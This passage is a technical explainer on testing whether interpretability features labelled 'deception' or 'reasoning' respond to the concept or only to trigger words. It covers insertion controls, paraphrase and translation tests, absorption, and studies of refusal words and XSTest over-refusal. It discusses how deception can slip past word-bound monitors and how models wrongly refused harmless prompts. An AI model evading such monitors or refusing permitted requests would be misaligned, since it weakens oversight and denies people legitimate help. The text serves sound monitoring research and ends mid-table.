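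In layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B, where insertion worked least well among the Gemma 3 configurations, the median activation was 26 on ordinary text, 69 after inserting three tokens and 144 on real reasoning. A typical activation after insertion was therefore only about half as high as on reasoning, although the averages were nearly equal, at 550 and 558. The average on ordinary text was 417.

Ma and colleagues compared texts with inserted tokens to unaltered texts, but not to texts with other words inserted in the same places. Three stray tokens at the start of a passage make it odd, and a feature could respond to that oddness. Putting the tokens at the start was the most effective method for about 70% of features in the one configuration where they report this, which makes this missing control more important. Anyone who repeats the test with "lie" should also test a neutral word of similar length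 and frequency.

Two further results don't depend on inserting trigger words. For 30% to 78% of the selected features, depending on the configuration, the 30 most activating tokens accounted for more than half of all activation. The two collections of reasoning texts also led to mostly different features. In layer 17 of Gemma-3-4B, only 11 of the 100 features selected with mathematics problems were also among the 100 selected with general questions. Features for reasoning itself should have appeared in both lists. The same check is easy to run on moral labels, by selecting "deception" features once with court reports and once with spy novels and counting how many appear both times.

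### Counterexamples and paraphrases

A feature that doesn't respond to inserted tokens could still respond to particular phrases. Ma and colleagues therefore ran another test on up to 20 context-dependent features from each configuration, for a total of 248 in the main experiments. To count as a genuine reasoning feature, a feature had to be active on reasoning, inactive on other texts that contain typical reasoning phrases, and stable under paraphrase.

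Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, received a feature's top tokens and some reasoning texts with the activation at each token, and proposed a pattern the feature might be detecting. It then wrote five texts that fit the pattern but contained no reasoning, and five paraphrases of the feature's strongest examples that kept the reasoning but changed the wording. A text without reasoning counted as a false positive if it activated the feature to more than 50% of the feature's maximum on the original examples, and a paraphrase counted as a false negative if it stayed below 5%. The search ended once there were three of each, or after ten rounds, and Gemini then classified the feature using all the evidence.

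None of the 248 features passed. Gemini classified 236 of them as confounds with high confidence. It examined another 117 features in the three models covered in the appendix, and none of those passed.

The published examples come from layer 22 of Gemma-3-4B. One feature responds to "I" in "First, I need to", and was strongly active on a text about removing the core of an apple. Another was active on a text from the reasoning collection that solves a children's division problem in the first person ("I should divide the total number of bananas"). It was inactive on a paraphrase that did the same division but began "The problem asks for an equal share of bananas". This second comparison is convincing because the arithmetic is the same and only the phrasing differs.

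One text that counted as free of reasoning is about working out which car tire is low by looking up the recommended pressure, which many people would call reasoning. Some paraphrases also lost the reasoning they were supposed to keep. One original plans how to think about the ethical risks of AI, while its paraphrase only states that the risks are greatest when developers collect data, so a true reasoning feature might well be inactive on it. Gemini also proposed the hypotheses, wrote the tests and judged the results, so the procedure would not catch Gemini's errors about what counts as reasoning.

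The main objection is that the criteria are too strict, and Ma and colleagues call their own definition "intentionally strict". The search allows 50 attempts at each kind of counterexample and needs only three to succeed. A feature that misses one paraphrase in ten would be useful for many purposes, but 50 attempts would produce about five misses, so the procedure could reject it.

The speed of the search partly answers this objection. An appendix gives figures for 153 of the 248 features, without explaining why the rest are missing, and 31% of those 153 needed a single round. In that round, at least three of five texts without reasoning activated the feature, and at least three of five paraphrases failed to. If a feature missed only one paraphrase in ten, it would miss three or more out of five less than 1% of the time. Most of these features therefore failed more than occasionally, at least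 on texts written to defeat them. The search doesn't estimate how often they would fail on the texts that a monitoring system processes.

The paper also has no positive control, such as the same procedure applied to a feature whose meaning nobody disputes, so it is unclear whether any feature can pass. The result of zero out of 248 could reflect either the features or the test. Anyone adapting the procedure to a "deception" feature should first run it on an uncontroversial feature from the same dictionary.

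A small steering experiment adds little evidence. Ma and colleagues amplified three of the top features in Gemma-3-12B while the model answered test questions. Accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 37.9% to between 13.6% and 33.3%, and accuracy on competition mathematics fell or stayed the same. They note that even an improvement would have proved nothing, because a feature that only makes the model write "wait" more often can change its results.

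### A mathematical reason to expect cue detectors

The first part of the report of their work that generalizes beyond reasoning is a theorem. Ma and colleagues consider a highly simplified model in which the activity on a reasoning text has two parts:

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

The direction $v_1$ stands for a cue such as "wait", which is the same in every text, and $a$ is its strength. The vector $g$ stands for everything that varies between texts, such as the phrasing and the order of the steps. It is random and spreads evenly over $k-1$ other directions. Its average squared length is 1 whatever the number of directions, so the varied part always has a total energy (squared length) of $b^2$ on average. The dictionary is perfect: it contains exactly these $k$ directions, all at right angles to each other. The only remaining pressure is sparsity. The activations $z$ minimize

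$$\lVert h - Wz \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

where the columns of $W$ are the directions and $\lambda$ sets the price of activity.

Because the directions are at right angles, each coordinate can be solved separately, and the solution is simple. Every coordinate shrinks toward zero by $\lambda/2$, and any coordinate smaller than that becomes exactly zero. The cue loses a fixed amount, from $a$ to $a - \lambda/2$. The varied part is worse off. Its energy is divided among $k-1$ coordinates, so each has a typical size of only $b/\sqrt{k-1}$, and with enough directions nearly all of them fall below the threshold. What matters is the ratio of the threshold to that typical size:

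$$u = \frac{\lambda/2}{b/\sqrt{k-1}} = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

The theorem states that the share of the varied part's energy that survives is, on average, at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}$$

The table shows this result for $\lambda/b = 0.5$. Because the bound is loose, the last column gives the exact share, computed from an expression in the proof.

| Directions of varied content ($k-1$) | $u$ | Upper bound on surviving share | Exact share |
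|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 48% | 15% |
| 64 | 2 | 5% | 1.2% |
| 144 | 3 | 0.3% | 0.04% |

A cue as strong as the whole varied part ($a = b$) keeps 56% of its energy in every row. A similar result holds for SAEs that keep a fixed number of the largest activations instead of penalizing activity. If such an SAE keeps five activations and the content varies over 1,000 directions, at most about 9% of the content's energy remains.

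Applying the theorem to moral labels depends on the assumption that the content has no stable direction of its own. If a model represents deception along one direction however people phrase it, that direction would play the part of $v_1$, and sparsity would preserve it as readily as the word "lie". The theorem explains why sparsity favors a cue over content that is different each time, but whether deception varies in this way inside a given model is an empirical question. The theorem also covers only how a finished dictionary encodes a vector, not how training produces the dictionary, and Ma and colleagues describe its value as motivational.

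### How far the reasoning results carry over

Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features chosen by contrastive selection. Their tests don't rule out features that respond partly to a cue and partly to reasoning, like the invented feature above with its concept effect of 12 points. They also don't rule out that a model spreads information about reasoning over many features. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, likewise says only that such tests "can challenge an abstract-reasoning label".

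Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, propose a measure that requires no inserted words, and they checked it against the insertion and paraphrase tests. For a token where the feature is active, they compute how much its activation would change if the input at each earlier position $t$ changed slightly. Scaling these influences so that they sum to 1 gives a distribution $p(t)$, and its entropy is the feature's "nonlocality":

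$$H = -\sum_t p(t)\,\log_2 p(t)$$

$H$ is 0 bits if only one token matters and 7 bits if 128 tokens matter equally. Features with higher nonlocality tended to respond less to inserted tokens (a rank correlation of −0.46), and the correlation with the paraphrase test was weaker, at 0.27. In pairs of one token-driven and one context-dependent feature, the measure ranked the two correctly 73% to 84% of the time. That is accurate enough to decide which of 500 features to test first, but not to replace the test. A high value also doesn't establish that a feature tracks a concept, since a feature for legal prose could depend on a whole paragraph.

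Lin and colleagues then applied the measure to features closer to moral labels. Other researchers had selected these features for helping a model resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safety training. Most of the effective ones had low nonlocality and responded to position in the prompt rather than to harmful intent. This is one case, but it shows that a feature can be useful for safety without representing the concept its use suggests.

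*Beyond Token Scale*, by Wang and colleagues, provides evidence on the other side. It separates cue words from the concept of backtracking, the moment in a chain of reasoning when a model gives up on a plan and tries another. For example, "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" has the concept without a cue word, and "Please wait by the entrance" has a cue word without the concept. The paper compares standard SAEs, which encode one token at a time, with SAEs trained on the average activity over a stretch of 32 to 512 tokens. With the cue words removed, the standard SAEs found fewer than 5% of the backtracking instances, while the best of the SAEs trained on averages found 66%.

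So the failures that Ma and colleagues found may have less to do with sparse features in general than with encoding each token separately. Averaging over a passage dilutes any single word but keeps meaning that persists throughout. However, such a feature can't show at which token a lie begins. The result comes from one layer of one model and concerns backtracking, not deception. The publicly labeled Neuronpedia dictionaries in the earlier examples all encode single tokens, so anyone checking one of those labels should expect the weaker performance.

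Moral features may depend on trigger words about as much as reasoning features do, or less. Texts about deception share words such as "lied" much as reasoning texts share "wait", and researchers select moral features by the same kind of contrast. Ma and colleagues extend their warning to features for refusal, some of which correlate with stock refusal phrases. But written-out reasoning is unusually formulaic. Many answers may begin with "First, I need to", and no phrase is nearly as common in accounts of lying. The 45% to 90% range is therefore a reason to run the insertion test on a moral feature, but it doesn't predict the result.

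### Ready-made texts with alarming words

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) already contains many of the word-only texts needed for labels about violence and harm, though it was built to test whether chatbots refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. It has 250 safe prompts, 25 for each of ten types, and 200 unsafe prompts that differ from them as little as possible. In one pair, the safe prompt is about killing a Python process (a running program) and the unsafe one is about killing a person.

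Models from 2023 often refused the safe prompts. Llama 2, with its original instructions, fully refused 38% of them, including one about where to buy a can of coke. Röttger and colleagues attributed this to "lexical overfitting", an excessive sensitivity to certain words. These refusal rates are now only of historical interest, but the prompts are still useful as test texts for features.

Of the ten types, only homonyms ("execute a plan") and figures of speech ("kill time") clearly belong in the word-only group, because nobody gets hurt. The "safe targets" type is doubtful for a violence label, since killing weeds and gutting a fish involve actual killing or cutting. Prompts about video games describe violence that isn't real, and prompts that ask for the definition of armed robbery or about historical atrocities are about violence even though they are safe to answer. That leaves about 50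 clean prompts out of 250. A feature that is active on the other 200 may be responding to violence, as its label says.

XSTest also lacks texts that express the concept without the trigger word, because its unsafe prompts generally keep that word. It can show that a feature responds to a word regardless of context, but not that it responds to violence described in other words. None of the ten prompt types is about lying, so testing a "deception" feature requires new prompts that use "lie" in unrelated senses, such as lying down, the lie of the land or a golf ball's lie.

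In "How do I kill a Python process?" and "How do I kill a person?", the words that differ come after "kill", so every feature has the same activation at "kill" in both prompts, as with "lying" in GPT-2. If the tester records only the highest activation in each prompt, a feature that peaks at "kill" will look like a pure word detector even if it distinguishes the two cases perfectly at "Python" and "person". To avoid this, the tester can read the activation at the end of the prompt or rewrite the pair so that the context comes first, as in "My Python script has frozen. How do I kill it?"

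### How much one word changes a refusal

*Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) shows how to measure word effects with better controls. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita tested eight open models, with up to 27 billion parameters, on 130 harmful requests that every model answered at least some of the time. Adding one unrelated word for something harmful to the end of each request raised the refusal rate by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model. The rest of the request was unchanged, so the added word caused the increase.

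Ordinary words in a request can also affect whether a model refuses it. Zhang and colleagues took harmless requests that the models refused and replaced one influential word in each with a synonym that had no association with harm. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 points, while replacing an unimportant word changed them by at most 2. Part of that drop may come from changes in meaning. Another model classified only 61% of the edited requests as requests for the same thing, and for those the drop was 2 to 16 points. Because synonyms are seldom perfect, a test of a moral feature also needs to check that the edits preserve meaning.

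To score single words, they looked for a direction in the models' activity, using a design that supplies the control missing from the insertion test above. They combined 96 prompts with 24 pairs of words, each pair consisting of a harm word and a neutral word of similar length, such as "bomb" and "garden". For prompt $p$ and pair $w$ they took the difference between the model's activity with the harm word and with the neutral one, just before the answer begins:

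$$D_{pw} = h^{\text{harm}}_{pw} - h^{\text{neutral}}_{pw} = \mu + A_p + B_w + I_{pw}$$

Subtracting removes the effect of the prompt itself and of having any stray word at the end. The result splits into a part $\mu$ shared by all combinations, a part $A_p$ specific to the prompt, a part $B_w$ specific to the word pair, and a remainder $I_{pw}$. In Qwen3.5-4B, the most closely studied model, the shared part accounted for 30% of the squared length and the word-specific part for 15%. Different harm words thus push the model in largely the same direction. Adding $\mu$ to a model's activity raised refusals in all eight models, while adding random directions of the same length had almost no effect.

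Zhang and colleagues used this direction to score 71,583 words by how far each one moved Qwen3.5-4B toward refusal. Slurs, sexual terms and words for violent crime scored highest. When they appended ten high-scoring words to harmless requests that the model almost never refused, refusals rose by 37 points more than with neutral words. In each of the eight models, the scores also predicted how 39 or 40 other words would rank by their effect on refusals, with rank correlations from 0.54 to 0.96.

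These results don't mean that the models only count words. Safe and unsafe requests in the XSTest prompts share the word "kill", yet the same direction scored a randomly chosen unsafe prompt higher than a randomly chosen safe one 94% to 99.8% of the time. In terms of the two-by-two test, refusal has both a word effect and a concept effect, and a large value for one does not imply a large or small value for the other.

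The study examines a refusal direction rather than an SAE feature, covers only English, and uses language models to judge responses. Its findings still matter for testing features. At the harm word itself, 70% to 88% of the difference from the neutral word was specific to that word and barely predicted refusal. The part shared across harm words became dominant only at the end of the prompt. Activations at "bomb" that make a feature look like a word detector may therefore be weak evidence of how the model treats the request, so it is worth recording activations at the end of the prompt too.

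The surrounding text also changes the size of a word's effect. "Bomb" ranked above 97% of words when Zhang and colleagues appended it to harmless requests that sounded suspicious, but above only 70% when the requests were plainly innocent. Across the whole vocabulary, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.32. The effect of inserting "lie" into recipes may therefore be quite different from its effect in emails or court transcripts. The word-only group should include the kinds of text that the feature will be used to monitor.

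## Testing with paraphrases and newly written examples

Inserting "lie" into a recipe can reveal false positives, where a "deception" feature activates although nobody is deceiving anyone, but not false negatives, where the feature stays inactive despite deception. False negatives are the more serious errors if the feature is used as an alarm, since people and models can easily deceive without using the word "lie". To find them, a tester removes the usual words from a deceptive text, keeps the deception, and checks whether the feature still activates.

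### A car sale without the word "lie"

Three invented versions of one sale show what the test needs.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Deception with the usual words | "He lied to the buyer about the cracked engine block, and it was fraud to hide the mechanic's report." |
| Deception without them | "The mechanic had shown him the crack in the engine block. He put the report in a drawer and told the buyer that the engine had never given any trouble." |
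| Honest sale | "The mechanic had shown him the crack in the engine block. He took the report out of a drawer and told the buyer that the engine would need replacing." |

A feature for the word "lied" should be active only on the first version, and a feature for deception should be active on the first two. A feature for faulty cars would be active on all three, so without the third, honest version it would be mistaken for a deception feature. The second and third versions have the same first sentence, so only the activations from "He put" and "He took" onward can distinguish them.

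One story proves little, so the full test has five steps:

1. List the words to avoid. These include "lie", "deceive", "fraud" and their variants, and also any word that keeps recurring in the feature's own top examples.
2. Write a version without these words and an honest version for each of, say, 60 stories on different subjects.
3. Ask people or a second model, who haven't seen the activations, whether anyone in the text tries to make someone believe something false. Discard the texts that fail.
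4. Fix the activation that counts as a response before running the feature.
5. Report the share of deceptive texts on which the feature is active, next to the share for the honest ones.

The third step is necessary because rewriting can change the meaning. Ma and colleagues treated paraphrases that failed to activate a "reasoning" feature as evidence against that label, but this means little unless the paraphrases still contain the reasoning. The fourth step matters because there is no standard threshold. If a feature's activation falls from 40 to 4, the feature survives if any activation above zero counts, but not if the threshold is half the maximum.

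If the feature is active on 27 of the 60 deceptive texts, its sensitivity is 45%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 33% to 57%. Adding several paraphrases of the same story would not narrow this interval much, because the feature tends to be active on all of them or none.

### How often ordinary paraphrases switch features off

It is hard to say whether 45% is low without knowing how other features do. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured this for whole dictionaries. They define the sensitivity of feature $i$ as

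$$S_i = \mathbb{E}_{x:\,A_i(x)=1}\;\mathbb{P}_{x' \sim \text{Para}(x)}\,[A_i(x') = 1]$$

where $A_i(x)=1$ means that the feature is active on text $x$, and $x'$ is a random paraphrase of $x$. In words, it is the share of paraphrases on which the feature is still active, averaged over texts on which it was active to begin with.

GPT-4o paraphrased 150 texts twice each, with instructions to keep the meaning but change the words and sentence structure. The researchers checked the results by hand and kept 295 pairs, about half of them for evaluation. They trained their own SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small and averaged the model's activations over each text before applying the SAEs. In the largest dictionary, features that are active on at least half of all tokens stayed active in the paraphrase 96% of the time. What the paper calls rare features, which are active on 0.5% to 5% of tokens, stayed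 active 59% of the time, and 47% on a second set of 1,712 pairs.

Some of these losses are not failures, because a feature for a word should become inactive when the word disappears. The researchers did not separate such features from the others. They also left out features below 0.5%, for lack of data. The GPT-2 "lying" feature, at 0.014%, is far below that limit.

Much of the loss arose because these are "TopK" SAEs, which score every feature and keep only the $k$ highest. A paraphrase can therefore switch a feature off by raising the scores of a few others slightly above its own. Huang and colleagues sorted active features into eight equal groups by their distance from the cutoff. In the nearest group, 94% became inactive after paraphrasing, compared with 0.6% in the farthest. Raising $k$ from 32 to 128 put more features near the cutoff and lowered the sensitivity of rare features from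 about 65% to 50%, while the size of the dictionary made little difference.

Tests of a moral feature in a TopK dictionary should start from texts on which the feature is far above the cutoff, because a small change to the text can otherwise push it out of the top k. SAEs with a separate threshold for each feature don't rank features this way, but a small change can still push a feature below its own threshold. Typical sensitivity also depends on the model. Rare features kept 93% to 99% sensitivity in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only about 65% to 67% in Gemma-2-9B. A "deception" feature is most fairly compared with equally common features from the same dictionary.

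### Testing a feature without its label

When a feature doesn't activate on a paraphrase, the label may be wrong and the feature may respond to something else. The feature may also be unreliable, activating on some instances of what it tracks but not on other, similar ones. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) tested reliability separately, without using the label.

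For each feature, GPT-4.1-mini read 15 short passages on which the feature was active, without any label, and wrote ten new texts of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts on which it was active. In the paper's illustration, a feature's passages mention watermelons, and so do the new texts.

They applied this to a dictionary of about a million features for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Most features did well, but a high label score doesn't guarantee that a feature is reliable. Of 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9 on a standard automatic test, 82 were active on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 on no more than a fifth.

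These failures may have occurred because GPT-4.1-mini wrote texts that didn't fit the features. To check, human annotators compared 102 texts with a feature's real examples without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of real activating texts, so poor fit doesn't explain most of the failures. At least one annotator was an author, but the blinding makes this less of a concern.

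The share of unreliable features is probably higher than 82 in 1,347. Tian and colleagues drew 10,000 features but could test only 2,061. The others either appeared too rarely or were inactive on too many of their own passages once those passages were cut to ten tokens on each side. The second filter would remove a feature that detects deception only from a whole paragraph.

Average sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries, at 0.85 to 0.87 for a million features and 0.92 to 0.94 for 65,000. At a fixed size, sensitivity rose with the number of features active at once, the opposite of what Huang and colleagues found. The results probably differ because texts modeled on examples usually keep the examples' characteristic words, while paraphrases replace them.

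For the same reason, high sensitivity in this test is no evidence for a moral label. If a feature responds only to "lied", all its examples contain "lied", and so will nearly all the new texts. The feature would correctly score close to 100%, because it reliably detects that word.

### Writing texts from the label

In trial runs, Tian and colleagues also gave the writer the feature's automatic label, and the new texts became less likely to activate the feature. They suspected that some labels were too general. The reverse test uses this effect. A model sees only the label and writes texts that fit it, and the tester checks whether they activate the feature. *FADE* (2025), a framework for evaluating labels, includes such a test, called "clarity".

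*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested labels for 300 features in each of six layers. A model wrote ten sentences from each label, and a sentence counted as a success if it activated the feature to at least half the maximum recorded on Neuronpedia. The table gives the average share of successes.

| Model and layer | Default Neuronpedia labels | Labels by GPT-5 | Labels by SAEExplainer |
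|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 21% | 39% | 46% |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | 28% | 49% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 34% | 54% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 25 | 28% | 47% | 52% |
| Gemma-2-27B, layer 10 | 38% | 35% | 54% |
| Gemma-2-27B, layer 22 | 16% | 19% | 27% |

The default labels, written by GPT-4o mini, also did poorly on a much easier test. A label passed if texts written to fit it activated the feature more, on average, than texts written not to fit it. Depending on the layer, 30% to 62% of the labels failed.

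SAEExplainer is a language model that He and colleagues trained to write better labels for sparse features. It receives a feature's direction and proposes several labels. Another model writes texts from each label, and training favors the labels whose texts activate the feature most.

GPT-5 labeled one feature in layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B as a grammar feature for third-person verbs ending in "-s". A sentence written from that label, about an analyst who "checks" figures and "signs" a report, produced an activation of 0. SAEExplainer's label was about film titles with the word "Hates", and a sentence listing three such titles produced an activation of 12.44. GPT-5's label was true of the examples, since "Hates" is a third-person verb ending in "-s", but it was far too broad.

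SAEExplainer's label may still not be exact. The successful sentence contains both "Hates" and film titles, so we can't tell whether the feature needs both. Testing "She hates Mondays" and a list of films without "Hates" would help separate the two. The success threshold is also a problem. Neuronpedia's recorded maximum for this feature was 2.97, less than a quarter of the new sentence's activation, so a sentence could pass with only about 12% of that activation.

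When testing a moral label, the writer also has to avoid the usual words, as in the car sale. Otherwise, a model asked to write about deception will probably use "lied", which will activate a feature for that word, and the "deception" label will pass even though it is wrong. Training on activations also rewards narrow labels, because the surest way to activate a feature is to repeat its strongest trigger. He and colleagues acknowledge that this can make labels miss a feature's broader meaning.

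Together, texts written from the examples and texts written from the label separate a bad label from a bad feature.

| Texts written from the examples | Texts written from the label, without the usual words | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | The label fits |
| Active | Inactive | The feature is reliable, but its label is wrong or too broad |
| Inactive | Inactive | The feature is unreliable, so the label can't be judged yet |
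| Inactive | Active | The examples were unrepresentative, and the tester should read more of them |

### How much label scores vary

Tests on new text take work, so it is tempting to rely on the scores that explainers' labels already have. Small differences between such scores mean little, as the comparison of two labels for "kill" suggested. van der Ben and colleagues measured where the variation comes from. They scored about 250 features in each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and changed one part of the procedure at a time. For each change they computed the intraclass correlation:

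$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between features and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of one feature's score when the procedure changes. A value near 1 means the score reflects the feature, and a value near 0 means it reflects the procedure. The table gives the values for two of the four scoring methods, with Pythia first and Apertus second.

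| What changed | Simulation | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| The text collection | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 |
| The random sample from one collection | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 |
| The explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 |
| The wording of the label | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 |

Rewording a label hardly affected the results for these two methods, but drawing another sample of text changed them greatly. This rewording keeps the texts fixed, so it is not the paraphrase test described above. Some variation between collections may be genuine, since a feature for legal prose should do worse on computer code. But the ten best features also overlapped less than expected by chance between the Pile and C4, and specialization can't easily explain that because both are general collections. Average scores stayed fairly stable throughout, so reporting only averages would hide the problem.

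van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation on several random samples. They treat scores as unreliable if the ICC is below 0.5, or if the top features overlap less than twice as much as chance predicts. Their own results cover one layer per model and one scorer. The same precaution makes sense for paraphrases, which are also a small sample of possible texts. Two people or models can each write a batch, and if the feature is active on 70% of one and 30% of the other, neither figure describes the feature well.

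### Paraphrasing a feature out of a text

A tester can also check a label by rewriting a text to remove what the label describes. If the label is right, this should have about the same effect as switching the feature off inside the model. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) did this in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* for programs that judge whether a person or an AI wrote a text.

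The researchers' detectors add up evidence from SAE features of Gemma-2-2B. For each active feature, they computed how much the detector's output changed when they set the feature to zero. They then gave Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite the feature's label and had it rewrite the document to remove only what the label described. Using 1,000 documents from each of two collections, they compared the change from zeroing each feature with the change from rewriting the document.

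On academic peer reviews, the two changes agreed well, with rank correlations of 0.69 to 0.81 and the same direction for 89% to 99% of features. On general text, the correlations were only 0.36 to 0.62, and the directions matched for 60% to 81% of features. Many of the most influential labels for peer reviews were explicitly lexical, such as 'the word "thorough"'. This may help explain the better agreement, because a rewriter can delete a word cleanly, while removing a concept without changing anything else is harder.

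The rewrites also changed features they did not target. In one detector for general text, the targeted features changed by an average of 0.25 on a normalized scale and the other features by 0.22, so the effect of such a rewrite provides little information about the targeted feature. Among features with high label scores, the changes averaged 0.63 and 0.27.

Dugan and colleagues also warn that their labels tend to be too broad. In an informal check, they turned some labels into search patterns and compared the matches with the real activations. About half of the labels were almost perfect, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

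This method can test a "deception" feature with two rewrites of the same story. The first describes the deception without words like "lied", and the second uses "lied" in a story where nobody is deceived ("Nobody had lied to the buyer"). If only the first rewrite switches the feature off, the feature depends on the word.

### When a more specific feature takes over

A feature can also fail to activate on a paraphrase because of how the dictionary divides up a concept. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a feature in layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B that was active on words starting with "s" but not on "short", even though the model could still spell the word. A second feature for "short" in its various spellings was active instead and also supplied the first-letter information. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption.

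Sparsity makes absorption profitable. Suppose the model's activity on "short" is $p + c$, where $p$ stands for "starts with S" and $c$ for everything else about the word. Both have length 1 and are at right angles. The SAE can rebuild this vector from two features, with directions $p$ and $c$, or from one feature with the direction $p + c$. Both reconstructions are perfect, but under the penalty from "Scaling Monosemanticity" they have different costs:

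$$\lambda\,(\lVert p\rVert + \lVert c\rVert) = 2\lambda \qquad\text{and}\qquad \lambda\,\lVert p + c\rVert = \sqrt{2}\,\lambda \approx 1.41\,\lambda$$

Activating one feature instead of two lowers the sparsity penalty, so training leaves the general feature inactive on "short". Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. But when a specific feature occurred only together with a general one, the general feature became inactive exactly where the specific one was active.

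They found absorption in all of the several hundred language-model SAEs they tested, and more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their tests concern first letters, but they warn that absorption could matter for detecting bias or deception. For instance, a general "deception" feature might be inactive on text about rolled-back odometers because the dictionary has a separate feature for odometer fraud. Conversely, Zhang, Yuan and Jiao (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate when it is more efficient for a dictionary to represent a family of related concepts by one shared direction than by separate features. Such a dictionary might have a feature for wrongdoing in general and none for deception.

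The simplest way to tell absorption from a trigger word is to vary the subject of the test texts. If a feature depends on "lied", it should be inactive on nearly all texts without the word, whether they are about cars, marriages or tax returns. If absorption is the cause, the feature should be active on most of these texts and inactive on a group with a shared subject, such as odometers. Adding "lied" back to a text where the feature was inactive is less informative, because absorption happens token by token and the general feature could become active at the new word under either explanation.

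The test that Chanin and colleagues used gives stronger evidence, and it can be adapted to deception in three steps:

1. Train a dense probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's whole activity at a layer instead of single features, to recognize deception. Its training texts should include deception without the usual words and innocent uses of those words, or it may learn the words too. If the probe also misses the failed paraphrases, the model may not represent the deception at that layer in a form the probe can read.
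2. If the probe recognizes them, look for another feature that is active on these texts and whose direction partly matches the probe's. For "short" the match was weak, a cosine similarity of 0.12, but the feature was about five times as active as the general one usually is.
3. Ask the model whether the seller misled the buyer, and remove the candidate feature while it answers. If the answer changes, remove only the part of the feature that matches the probe's direction. If that part accounts for the change, the specific feature has absorbed the concept.

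This procedure misses cases in which several features each contribute part of the effect. It also stops working in late layers, because by then the model has copied the information to later tokens. In Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues could not apply it beyond layer 17.

A feature that responds to a trigger word needs a new label. If a feature has lost cases to absorption, its label can stay, but an alarm would also have to include the more specific features that absorbed those cases. This group of features needs its own paraphrase test, since *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reports that the set of active features does not change in step with the meaning of a text.

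## Testing in other languages

Translation changes nearly every word of a text but keeps its meaning. A "deception" feature that depends on the English word "lied" should be inactive on a Russian or Chinese version of the car sale, while one that responds to deception itself should stay active. Translation also separates the two senses of "lie". Spanish uses *mentir* for telling a lie and *acostarse* for lying down, so a Spanish version of "Lie down for ten minutes after the injection" contains no word for deceiving.

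This reasoning works for a single English trigger word, but neither a positive nor a negative result is conclusive alone. A feature can respond to the word for "lie" in many languages, and a feature for deception can fail to activate in a language for reasons unrelated to trigger words.

### Setting up the test

The stories from the paraphrase test are a good starting point, because each has a deceptive and an honest version. The test then takes four steps:

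1. Translate both versions into several languages, including some in other scripts. European languages share many word pieces with English, so a feature for "manipul" could also be active on German *manipulieren* and Spanish *manipular*. Hindi and Chinese rule this out.
2. Have native speakers check that each translation keeps the meaning and reads naturally.
3. Ask the model, in each language, whether anyone in the story deceives anyone.
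4. Keep the activation threshold used for English, and report the share of deceptive and honest texts that activate the feature in each language.

Having native speakers check the translations matters even with a strong translator. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 translated 300 English paraphrases into Russian and Serbian. Native speakers compared these with professional translations of the original sentences and corrected 9% of the Russian sentences and 29% of the Serbian ones. About a quarter of the Serbian sentences had the wrong meaning.

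The honest versions serve as harmless controls. Suppose a feature is active on these numbers of texts, out of 60 of each kind (the numbers are invented):

| Language | Deceptive | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| English | 52 | 3 |
| Russian | 44 | 4 |
| Hindi | 49 | 46 |

Only the Russian result supports the feature's label. The feature responds more to deceptive texts in Hindi than in Russian, but it is active on nearly any Hindi story, including honest ones.

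Controls also correct for length. Karne's original sentences averaged 26 tokens in English and 45 in Serbian written in Cyrillic, so a feature has more chances to be active somewhere in the Serbian text. The honest and deceptive versions of a story are about the same length, so a feature has about as many chances to be active in each.

### Why a pass is weak evidence

Neuronpedia labels a feature in layer 34 of Gemma 3 27B "deception, lying, dishonesty". The feature belongs to a transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but predicts the output of one of the model's processing steps from its input instead of rebuilding a vector. The feature's top promoted token is "deception", followed by झूठ (Hindi for "lie"). The top ten also include "lying", "dishonesty", the Chinese character 谎 ("lie") and the Bengali word মিথ্যা ("false").

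No single English word can explain this list. But a feature that is active on "lie", झूठ and 谎 could promote the same tokens as a feature that is active on deception in any wording. The stored page has no activating passages to distinguish the two. The label may not be independent evidence either, since the name of the labeling method suggests that the explainer's input included the promoted tokens.

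The tokens that the feature makes least likely are another reason for caution, because they include words for "details" in six languages. Directions in this model may tend to raise or lower the probability of a word and its translations together, whatever the feature represents. If so, a multilingual list is weaker evidence that the feature represents a concept than it appears to be.

The tester has to repeat the paraphrase test within each language to distinguish a multilingual word detector from a concept detector. The table lists the expected results for three ideal features.

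| Text | Feature for English "lie" | Feature for "lie" in many languages | Feature for deception |
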